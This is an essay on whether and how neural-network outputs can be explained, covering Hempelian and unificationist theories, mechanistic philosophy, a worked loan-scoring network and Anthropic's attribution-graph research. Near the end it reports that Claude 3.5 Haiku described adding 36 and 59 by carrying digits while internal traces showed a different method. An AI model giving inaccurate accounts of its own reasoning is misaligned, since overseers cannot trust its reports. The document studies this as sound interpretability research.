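Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, whatever their size, because a description of the weights, the architecture and the input meets the standards of established theories of scientific explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time.

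On the deductive-nomological theory, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, an explanation is a valid argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law that the argument cannot do without. One can explain why a steel ball moved across a table by citing the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone put a magnet near the ball. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a network's weights and architecture can play the part of the laws. The loan refusal then becomes the following deduction:

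- **Law 1:** For every applicant, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2).
- **Law 2:** For every applicant, h2 = max(0, x2 − 1).
- **Law 3:** For every applicant, s = 2·h1 − 3·h2.
- **Law 4:** The bank refuses every applicant whose score is below 0.
- **Fact:** This applicant has x1 = 3 and x2 = 2.
- **Conclusion:** Her score is −1, and the bank refuses her.

Hempel's inductive-statistical theory uses statistical laws instead. For example, a mutation in the BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer more probable, which helps explain why a particular woman with the mutation has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this theory to explain a network's accuracy by its training, but that leaves single outputs unexplained. The theory might suit language models better. They usually pick each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so a high probability could explain why a model picked a particular token.

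In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical theory, explaining an event means citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because two sound waves of opposite phase meet. In a neural network, the processes would be the layers' operations, and the interactions would be the signals between units. The new mechanists explain a phenomenon by the entities and activities that regularly bring it about. In a network, these would be the units and the signals they pass on, although mechanists require more than a list of parts. Erasmus and his co-authors stop their explanation at this level and leave out the hardware unless there is some sign that the classification depends on it, as it would for the applicant who was denied a loan because of a rounding error.

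They conclude that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, and call this the indefeasibility thesis. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from any larger set of laws that together entail that law. In the loan deduction, one could split Law 1 into z = x1 − x2 and h1 = max(0, z). The conclusion would still follow if one kept splitting laws and adding premises until there were a trillion of them.

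Complexity does make understanding harder, because understanding also requires that someone grasp the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that people can therefore explain things they do not understand. They reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

The distinction is useful because engineers who call a network unexplainable often have all of its weights but lack an account they can grasp. But it also sets a low standard for explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that a full description of a very simple model can answer why someone got a certain result. He denies that the entire history of an output explains it, because the history is too large to grasp and not all of it is relevant. Defenders of the indefeasibility thesis can reply that the size of the history affects only understanding,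 but the objection about relevance is harder to answer.

### Hexed salt and idle steps

A valid deduction can rest on a fact that is irrelevant to the result. Suppose someone casts a spell on some table salt and drops it into water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt is hexed, so it dissolves. Both premises are true, and the conclusion would not follow without the general premise. Yet the spell does not explain why the salt dissolves, since salt dissolves without it.

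Erasmus and colleagues hold that, in this example, adding irrelevant claims about hexing makes the explanation much worse but does not stop it from being one. The claim that all and *only* hexed salt dissolves would not be an explanation, because it is false. But the example works without the word "only". "All hexed salt dissolves" is true, and their version of the deductive-nomological theory does not rule it out.

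They also say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way, but it is hard to see what would guarantee this. If the loan network had a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2), with a weight of 0 in the final score, the applicant's trace would also include the lines 3 + 2 = 5 and 0 · 5 = 0. The deduction would still be valid and every line would be true, but a reader might well conclude that the sum of the applicant's income and debt had counted against her. Training rewards low error, and a unit that contributes nothing to a particular output does not raise the error. Likewise, the Digitalis Advisor performed well despite all its record-keeping.

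A trace does not show which of its steps mattered. Finding that out also requires an experiment or a proof to show whether changing a step would change the output. A complete trace is certain to contain the steps that made the difference, but its completeness is also a weakness in an explanation, because those steps may be buried among many that did not.

### Does complexity count against an explanation?

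Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that the indefeasibility thesis holds on all four theories but argues that it fails on a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationism. According to Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. For example, physicists can use Newton's laws of motion and gravitation to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the tides.

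A set of patterns explains better if it covers a wider range of phenomena and needs fewer kinds of premises. It should also be stringent, with tight limits on what can fill the blanks in each pattern. For example, only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities can go into Newton's formulas. Without this condition, a logical form like "If A then B; A; therefore B" would count as unifying everything.

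Prasetya finds that the mammogram network is stringent enough, since only the pixel values of an image can fill its blanks. But it covers only breast images, and it has a huge number of premises because every weight counts as a separate one. He dismisses joining them into a single premise with "ands" as a logical game. He concludes that such networks have no unifying explanation unless someone can find a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow. He adds that unificationists regard the efficient organisation of beliefs as an objective kind of understanding. If they are right, explanation and understanding are less separate than the defenders of the thesis suppose.

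Erasmus and Brunet replied in 2022 that neural networks are also explainable in the unificationist's sense, and that interpretation methods are a way for machine learning to achieve unification. Prasetya's way of counting premises is open to challenge, which supports their view. An astronomer deriving how a galaxy's stars move needs the mass and position of each star, but these billions of values are inputs to a few formulas, not separate principles. A network's weights could be treated as values too. Every unit would then follow one pattern, a weighted sum followed by a simple function, whether the network's task involved mammograms, loans or poems.

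This gain comes with a loss of stringency. Large enough networks can approximate practically any continuous function if they have the right weights. A pattern that leaves the weights open therefore excludes hardly anything, and almost all the information about why this network gave this output lies in the weights' values. Prasetya thus seems right about the raw list of weights. By his own condition, though, the network would have a unifying explanation if researchers found a few principles that summed up what millions of weights do, and many interpretation methods aim to find such principles. Researchers would use the trace to work out this explanation, but the trace alone would not provide it.

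### Are weights laws, and can anyone check them?

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, directly attacks the application of the four theories. He writes that the thesis that opaque models are scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output. Erasmus and colleagues also reject the trivial reading, since they are interested in explanations that people actually give, so the dispute is about whether such a description can always be given.

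Páez first argues that a network contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded summaries of particular facts. A trained network, according to Páez, is such a summary, made up of a great many statements about individual weights, fitted to one set of data for one purpose. He thinks the reply to Prasetya depends on the same mistaken deductive account.

This describes individual weights well. The lines of the loan deduction are more general, because they hold for every possible applicant, including people who will never apply. They refer to one particular object, the bank's network, but Galileo's law of falling bodies also refers to one, the Earth. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed for derived laws of this kind, which follow from more fundamental laws. Law 1 similarly follows from the general rule for calculating a hidden unit, together with the values of the unit's weights. It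 is doubtful whether that general rule is a law or just a decision by engineers. If it is not a law, the deduction fails Hempel's test, but this would matter less because Páez himself notes that philosophers now regard Hempel's theories as museum pieces.

His second argument is that nobody can check whether the description is true. He appeals to the problem of identifiability, which is that even a very large set of training data may be compatible with many different settings of a network's parameters. In the loan network, for example, doubling the weights that lead into h1 and halving the weight that leads out of it changes the formulas to h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2) and s = 1·h1 − 3·h2. Every applicant still gets the same score, so nobody could tell from any amount of data about applicants and scores which version the bank uses.

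But the bank does not need to infer its parameters from data, because an engineer can open the file where they are stored and see whether the weight is 2 or 1. Anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. Identifiability limits only people who have to infer the parameters from outside. Páez's argument is therefore stronger for people without access, such as the refused applicant or the customers of a company that keeps its model secret, who have to trust the company that a trace is genuine.

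Equivalent networks raise a different problem for the trace. For the applicant (3, 2), h1 is 1 in the original network and 2 in the rescaled one. Both values are correct for their networks, but the difference between them could not matter to anyone who wants to know why the bank refused her. A complete record inevitably includes such details. This is a fairly good reason to call much of the trace irrelevant, though a poor reason to call it false.

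Páez also points out that in a nonlinear network the effect of each input depends on the others, so even someone who sees all the weights may be unable to connect them with the features of the input. Defenders of the indefeasibility thesis would say that this person has an explanation she does not understand. Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" here and ask whether people understand a system well enough to use it successfully.

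### A calculation or a chain of causes?

Salmon's theory and the new mechanism both require causes, and Páez thinks that a network has them only by analogy, because its units pass numbers, not physical quantities, to one another. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, draws a more constructive conclusion from this, that outputs do have explanations, but mathematical ones. He argues that a trained model is an abstract object, a function specified in software. The same model can run on a phone or in a data centre. Each run is a causal process, but the model is not identical to any run, so strictly speaking it contains no causes.

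In his view, counterfactual dependence takes the place of causation. The applicant's score depends on her debt because a debt of €10,000 would have given her a score of 4 instead of −1. Such claims are puzzling in pure mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5, and some philosophers resort to impossible worlds to make sense of them. With a trained model, one can usually check such a claim by running the model on another input.

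A harder problem is that explanations have a direction that equations lack. Given the loan formulas, an income of €30,000 and a score of −1, one can deduce that the applicant owes €20,000, because no other debt produces that score. This deduction is as valid as the original one, but her score does not explain her debt. Some philosophers have suggested that the direction comes from uniqueness, since an input fixes the output while many inputs can lead to the same output. Buijsman is not convinced, partly because some tools find a single closest input for any desired output. He proposes that the direction comes from the order of execution instead. A program must calculate h1 before s, so the score depends on h1 and not the other way round.

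The deciding factor is which values a step uses. Time alone cannot decide, because the program may calculate h1 and h2 in either order and neither depends on the other. Buijsman's solution also reintroduces causation, since he grants that one can rely on the causal order in the machines that run the program.

The mathematical and the causal view are easier to reconcile if they answer different questions. Why the network assigns −1 to (3, 2) is a question about a function, and the eight-line calculation answers it whether a computer or a person carries it out. Why the bank's computer refused this woman on Tuesday is a question about an event, and the calculation answers it only if the computer did what the formulas prescribe. Buijsman says that the abstract model and the running program give the same results as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. This needs care,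 because nothing malfunctioned when the computer refused the applicant with an income of €25,000 and a debt of €16,000, yet her exact score of 0 cannot explain the refusal. One could reply that the model is really the function with the rounding included. The mathematical explanation then works again, but nobody could write it down without knowing how the machine stores numbers.

A calculation can contain irrelevant steps as easily as any other deduction, but mathematics also offers alternatives to calculating line by line. A debt of €20,000 lowers an applicant's score by 3 points, and every €10,000 by which her income exceeds her debt raises it by 2, so she would have needed an excess of at least €15,000. She had only €10,000. This short argument uses the same formulas as the trace, but it also shows why applicants with her debt need an income of at least €35,000, which readers of the trace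 would have to work out themselves.

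## What turns a list of steps into the description of a mechanism?

The trace of the loan refusal lists eight operations but doesn't show which of them mattered. To describe a mechanism, you have to group such operations into parts, say what each part does, and show how the parts together produce the result. Philosophers of biology developed this idea around 2000, and some philosophers of AI now want researchers to study neural networks much as biologists study cells. This research is mostly about how a model works in general, so explaining a single output also requires facts about what the parts did in that case.

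### Entities, activities and organisation

The new mechanists think that scientists often explain a phenomenon by describing what produced it rather than by deriving it from a law. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) based their account on neurobiology and molecular biology. Their paper, *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from start to finish. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what those things do, such as binding or bending. Organisation includes where the entities are, and when and how fast they act.

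One of their examples is the change in voltage when a signal reaches the end of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. The arriving signal repels a positively charged part of a channel protein, which turns and opens a pore. Other parts of the protein move into the pore, and their charges let only sodium ions through. These positive ions flow in, and the voltage inside peaks at about +50 millivolts. Each stage produces the next, and the explanation would have a gap wherever biologists could not say how.

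The start conditions include more than the arriving signal. Machamer and colleagues avoid the word "input" because most of these conditions, such as the shape of the channel, are part of the mechanism rather than something that enters it. The weights of a neural network are also part of the mechanism. In the loan network, the start conditions are the applicant's income and debt, the weights, and the bank's rule that a score below 0 means refusal. Unit h1 supplies her surplus income, h2 supplies her excess debt, and the output unit combines the two. This account uses the same arithmetic as the trace, but it groups the lines by part and describes what each part does.

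Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a pile of sand, whose grains are interchangeable, with a clock, whose parts must be in the right places. If we swapped the output unit's weights for h1 and h2, the neighbour who earns €40,000 and owes €20,000 would score −4 instead of 1. The refused applicant, (3, 2), would still score −1 because both of her hidden units have the value 1, so her case alone would not show that the arrangement matters.

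Every description of a mechanism has to stop at some level of detail. According to Machamer and colleagues, descriptions in each field "bottom out" in entities and activities that its researchers treat as unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions and leave the quantum physics of chemical bonds to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry that Craver co-wrote, also treats levels as relative. One thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of that other thing, so no single set of levels applies to all mechanisms. For the applicant (3, 2), the description can stop at the units. For the applicant whose score is exactly 0 but was computed as slightly negative because of rounding, it has to include how the computer stores numbers.

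### Gaps and false mechanisms

Craver has since set out standards for mechanistic explanations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. An explanation must do more than redescribe the phenomenon. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has hallucinogenic powers, for example, only redescribes its effect. An explanation should also cite only relevant factors, match how the mechanism actually works, be complete enough for its purpose, and be intelligible to people with the right background. The statement that the loan network refuses everyone who owes €20,000 and earns less than €35,000 is true, but it fails the first standard because it relates inputs to outputs and leaves out everything in between.

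Research on protein synthesis illustrates two other ways a description can fall short. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the energy source and where synthesis happens, but no step that puts the amino acids in the right order. Machamer and colleagues call such a description a sketch, because it has gaps that nobody can yet fill. A schema also omits details, but scientists could supply them. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema today. "The hidden layers pick out the relevant features" would be a sketch of almost any large network.

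In 1954 James Watson suggested that amino acids drop into holes in RNA, and that the bases around each hole determine which amino acid fits. These holes would have put the amino acids in the right order. But most of a cell's RNA was later found to be very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for their different proteins. Watson had described how the mechanism could work rather than how it does work. Machamer and colleagues accept that such an account can make a phenomenon intelligible even though it is false. An explanation of an AI output can likewise be clear, detailed and free of gaps, and still describe steps that the model never took.

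### Silencing the hidden units

Craver also proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. The candidate must be inside the system, some intervention on the candidate must change what the system does, and some intervention on what the system does must change the candidate. For example, a neuroscientist might stimulate a brain region to see whether memory changes, and then give people a memory task to see whether activity in the region changes.

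Both kinds of intervention are easy to carry out on the loan network. Silencing a unit means setting its value to 0 by hand and leaving everything else as it was.

| Intervention on the case (3, 2) | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 | Refused |
| Silence h2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Granted |
| Silence h1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | Refused |
| Raise income to €40,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Granted |
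| Reduce debt to €10,000 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Granted |

Both units pass the test as parts of the mechanism that produces the score, because silencing either one changes the score, and some changes to the applicant's circumstances alter both the unit and the score. However, only h2 made the difference to the refusal. The bank would have granted the loan without h2 but would still have refused it without h1, which worked against the refusal. The trace contains the numbers needed to work this out, but not the conclusion itself.

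Silencing also filters out irrelevant details that a complete record has to include. Silencing the idle third unit imagined earlier, whose weight in the score is 0, would leave the score at −1. In the rescaled network, where h1 is 2 instead of 1 and counts half as much, silencing gives the same two scores as in the original.

However, the result depends on the intervention. If someone set h1 to 2 instead of 0, the score would be 1 and the bank would grant the loan. The refusal therefore also depended on h1 being so low, which is what matters in a comparison with the neighbour who earns more. Silencing identifies the unit whose activity brought about the refusal, but not every change that would have prevented it.

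A part of the model's mechanism does not necessarily contribute to every output. For someone with no income and a debt of €20,000, h1 is already 0, so setting it to 0 does not change that person's score, even though h1 is still a working part of the network.

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* reports an objection to this test that Baumgartner and Casini raised in 2017. An ideal intervention changes one thing independently of another, but nobody can manipulate a whole independently of its parts. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich replied by treating the test as evidence for a simpler claim, that the part lies on the causal path between the system's input and its output. This reply suits the loan network well because unit h2 lies between the applicant's debt and her score, and an engineer can change its value without changing her debt or h1.

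### Does more detail make a better explanation?

Craver and David Kaplan argue that an explanation needs some details of the mechanism, and that a complete one would contain all the relevant details and no others. Some philosophers have accused the new mechanists of believing that more detail always improves an explanation, but Craver denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that people have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. In his own encyclopedia entry, Craver complains that scientists often use the latest tools to collect ever more data about irrelevant aspects of a system.

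By this standard, a line about an idle unit makes an explanation worse. Which other lines are relevant depends on the question. Explaining why the score was exactly −1 requires all the numbers, but explaining why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it requires only the fact that h1 was below 1.5, given that h2 was 1. That fact is less precise than "h1 was 1", but it tells the applicant more about what the refusal depended on.

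Craver and Kaplan's standard is hard to apply to a large network, because we have to know which details are relevant before we can tell whether any are missing. Two experiments were enough to identify the relevant parts of the loan network, but in a model with billions of parameters, identifying them takes most of the effort.

### Studying a network like an organism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explaining an event by its causal history from explaining a capacity by the parts that underlie it. Refusing an applicant on a particular day is an event, while the ability to sort applicants is a capacity. Philosophers who apply new mechanist philosophy to AI are mainly interested in capacities.

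Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, criticise explainable AI for a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop separate tools for separate situations and the results together do not explain how a model works as a whole. They want researchers to coordinate many methods, as life scientists do, to uncover the model's functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together.

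One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the label would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

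Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. They generated images that activated individual neurons as strongly as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons in the first five layers into families. Starting from neurons that seemed to detect curves, they traced the connections back to the input and found that simple pattern detectors feed line detectors, which in turn feed curve detectors. To rule out that the neurons recognised particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with various colours and fills. One of the researchers also set the weights of a new network by hand according to this account, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. A few sentences can describe what the circuit does, even though it has more than 50,000 parameters.

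This is strong evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves. It does not explain why the model gave one photograph a particular label, because the curve detectors may have been active without affecting the label, just as h1 was active without causing the refusal. Kästner and Crook do not claim that it does, and they grant that existing tools are sometimes sufficient for particular cases. Knowledge of a model's organisation can still help, as the CLIP example shows. Machamer and colleagues say that a schema explains what happened in a specific nerve cell once someone fills in that cell's details. To explain the mistake about the apple, one would similarly have to show that this image activated the relevant neurons and that silencing them changes the answer.

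Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the research as combining decomposition, localisation and recomposition. In the loan network, decomposition would mean supposing that the task consists of rewarding surplus income and penalising large debts. Localisation would mean varying the inputs, watching the units, and finding that h1 rewards surplus income and h2 penalises large debts. Recomposition would mean building a new network from this description and checking whether it behaves like the original.

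Rabiza expects such analysis to show how a model's computations lead to individual decisions, but concedes that it may not provide Creel's run transparency, which includes knowing how a program processed a particular input. The two claims are compatible if the analysis supplies only part of the explanation. It shows that the loan network weighs surplus income against excess debt, but only the trace shows that both units had the value 1 for this applicant.

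Strict mechanists might object that a neural network is too abstract to be a mechanism, since no physical neurons correspond to its units. Rabiza replies that one can define a computing mechanism by what its parts do, whatever they are made of, and that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches" that leave out the hardware. "Schema" would be the better word under Machamer and colleagues' definition, since engineers can supply the missing details when they need them, as in the case of the rounding error.

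### What counts as mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for the internal parts behind a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks. Such an explanation must be "model-level" (it concerns the network itself), "ontic" (it cites things that really exist inside the network), "causal-mechanistic" (it follows the causes from step to step) and "falsifiable" (it could turn out to be false).

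Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's own at each layer, over some range of inputs. A description that reaches the same outputs through different intermediate values can be only behaviourally faithful.

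Researchers want to explain how networks generalise, that is, how they use regularities in their training data to deal with new cases. Narrowing the range of inputs to a single applicant would make the standard too easy to meet. For the applicant (3, 2), a description of the loan network would be just as faithful to the version without the max function, because the two differ only for other applicants. Researchers therefore have to look at more than one output to establish which mechanism produced any one of them.

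### Do networks have parts with stable roles?

All these proposals assume that networks divide into understandable parts. Individual neurons are often poor candidates, because many respond to several unrelated things. Rabiza worries that large networks may be non-decomposable, meaning that each component depends on so many others that its own contribution cannot be isolated. He also notes that the successes were small in scale. The curve study dealt with a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer of a 22-layer network, and a well-known study of language models by the AI company Anthropic used a single-layer model.

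Kästner and Crook answer that the parts may be patterns spread over many neurons rather than individual neurons. If the same pattern recurs throughout a network, there is less to explain than the number of parameters suggests. Researchers who study these networks also have advantages over neuroscientists, since they know every weight and can perform any intervention they like. Kästner and Crook think that how far a network can be taken apart is a matter of degree, and that researchers can only find out by trying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

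The objection is less damaging for explanations of single outputs. Many mechanists have dropped regularity from the definition of a mechanism, so something that works only once can count as one. Even if a group of neurons does different jobs for different inputs, silencing it could still show what it contributed to this output. But nobody could describe its role in general terms or expect it to do the same job again.

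Even a network that divides into parts may do so in several ways. To look for parts, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a larger number of features. In the Anthropic study, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language and Hebrew text. With other settings, the same method finds coarser or finer features, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. Many take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true parts.

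In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there must be "One True Decomposition". Life scientists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

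The loan network supports them. For anyone whose income exceeds her debt and whose debt exceeds €10,000, its formulas simplify to s = 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3. The refused applicant's score is then 6 − 10 + 3 = −1. This divides the score by input instead of by unit, and it shows that each additional €10,000 of debt lowers her score by 5 points, 3 through h2 and 2 through h1. An engineer who wants to soften the penalty needs the division into units, while the applicant would probably learn more from the division into inputs. The finding that only h2 made the difference comes from the division into units, and it does not mean that h2 accounts for the whole effect of her debt. Pluralism of this kind still rules out the supposed income requirement of €35,000, which, unlike the two divisions, does not follow from the network's actual formulas.

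### Explanations from topology

If a network is too entangled to take apart, its overall structure might still explain its behaviour. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, adopts a theory by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. On this theory, a topological property, such as a pattern of connections, explains an empirical fact if changing the property would have changed the fact and citing the property answers the question someone asked. Such explanations are usually not causal. They need few variables and do not depend on the values of individual weights, so they scale better to large networks.

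Rabiza's simplest example comes from Olah. A network has to sort points on a line into two classes. Class A lies in the middle, between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B lies on both sides, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with only one hidden unit must fail, because the unit's value can only rise or only fall along the line. A threshold on that value cuts the line once, but separating the middle from both sides takes two cuts. Two hidden units can make both cuts, for instance at −1/2 and 1/2. The failure with one unit follows mathematically, so no experiment is needed to show it.

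This is a good explanation of why the network cannot classify all the points correctly, and a list of its calculations would hide the reason. Rabiza goes too far in saying that a network with two units *would* succeed, since training would still have to find suitable weights. He also notes that in such a simple network the topology and the causal structure coincide, so the example can't show that a topological explanation would succeed in a large network where the search for mechanisms fails.

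The explanation is also less informative about single outputs. If the network makes its one cut at −1/2 and assigns everything to the right to class A, it misclassifies the point 0.8. If it cuts at 1/2 and assigns everything to the left to class A, it classifies 0.8 correctly but misclassifies −0.8. Both networks have one hidden unit, so only their weights explain why the first misclassifies 0.8.

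## How are the steps behind one answer traced inside a language model?

Single neurons are often poor candidates for the parts of a mechanism, so describing the mechanism behind a language model's answer first requires finding better ones. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for this that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to one output and how much each feature influenced the next. Some of these graphs have revealed intermediate steps that nobody could have inferred from the model's answers. However, the graphs describe a simplified copy of the model, and they gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. By December 2026, Anthropic's team had turned to more immediate safety problems.

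### A more readable copy of the model

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds its results to them. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's list separately, using neurons that work much like h1 and h2.

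Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep the attention layers and replace the MLPs with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder. They call its units features and train it to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with as few active features as possible. If x(ℓ) is the list of numbers that reaches layer ℓ, the transcoder calculates the activity of that layer's features, a(ℓ), and an imitation of the MLP's output, ŷ(ℓ):

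- a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))
- ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

E and D are tables of weights that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU resembles the loan network's max(0, z), but returns zero until z passes a threshold. In the second formula, a feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty matters because rarely active features often stand for something people can recognise, such as a particular word or the state of Texas.

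The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active on each token. The researchers also built a copy of an 18-layer research model and tested it on prompts that the original had completed correctly but without great confidence. The copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

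### From one prompt to a graph

A copy that is right half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt by adding an error term wherever its numbers differ from the original's. Suppose a copy of the loan network gave h2 the value 0.8 instead of 1 for the applicant (3, 2). Her score would be 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and an error term of −0.6 would restore the correct −1. The corrected copy always produces the original's output for that prompt, but nothing in the graph explains where the error terms come from.

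The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values they had in the original model. The graph can then show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model fetched it from there. With these patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The contribution of a source s to a target t is its activity times the weight of all the direct paths between them:

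A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

For the refused applicant's score, h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −3. In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph by removing nodes and arrows that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes but reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

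Researchers do most of the remaining steps by hand. They look at texts that activate a feature, label it, and group features that play the same role. For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered for this completion. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

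The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the activity of one group of features in the original and check whether the other groups and the output respond as the diagram predicts. They usually set the group's activity to a negative multiple of its normal value rather than to zero. This is a rough test, because a feature's activity is never negative in normal operation. Setting h2 to −1 would raise the applicant's score to 5, whereas setting it to 0 raises the score only to 2. A negative setting can therefore show that a part has influence, but it exaggerates how much the part contributed to the actual result.

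The tests have two other weaknesses. The researchers usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. The way the intervention works also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so the researchers treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

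The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features then combined with features for naming a capital to activate features that promoted the word "Austin". On the shorter route, the Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly.

The researchers then inhibited the groups one at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

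In another test, researchers took the features for California from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than inhibition alone because the hypothesis predicted this particular wrong answer, whereas damaging a network can change its answer in many ways. The test does not show how much each route contributed to the original answer, so "the model worked it out via Texas" is true but incomplete.

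### How Haiku added 36 and 59

Feature labels are easier to check in arithmetic, because researchers can run a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer and activated a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits. It activated a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which determined that the answer ends in 5, and the two routes together led to 95.

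When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the route for last digits failed but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two routes, but exactly how the routes combine remains unclear.

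When asked how it had got 95, Haiku answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation, and found the same features as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a separate process. The graph let them compare the method the model described with evidence of the one it used, though this example doesn't settle whether models' written reasoning generally explains their answers.

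The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This supports the label, since the feature was used for the same addition in a text that contained no written sum.

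### Where the graphs explain little

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases because the method had worked on them. They say that even in these cases, their account captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases where the method failed show which kinds of answers it cannot explain.

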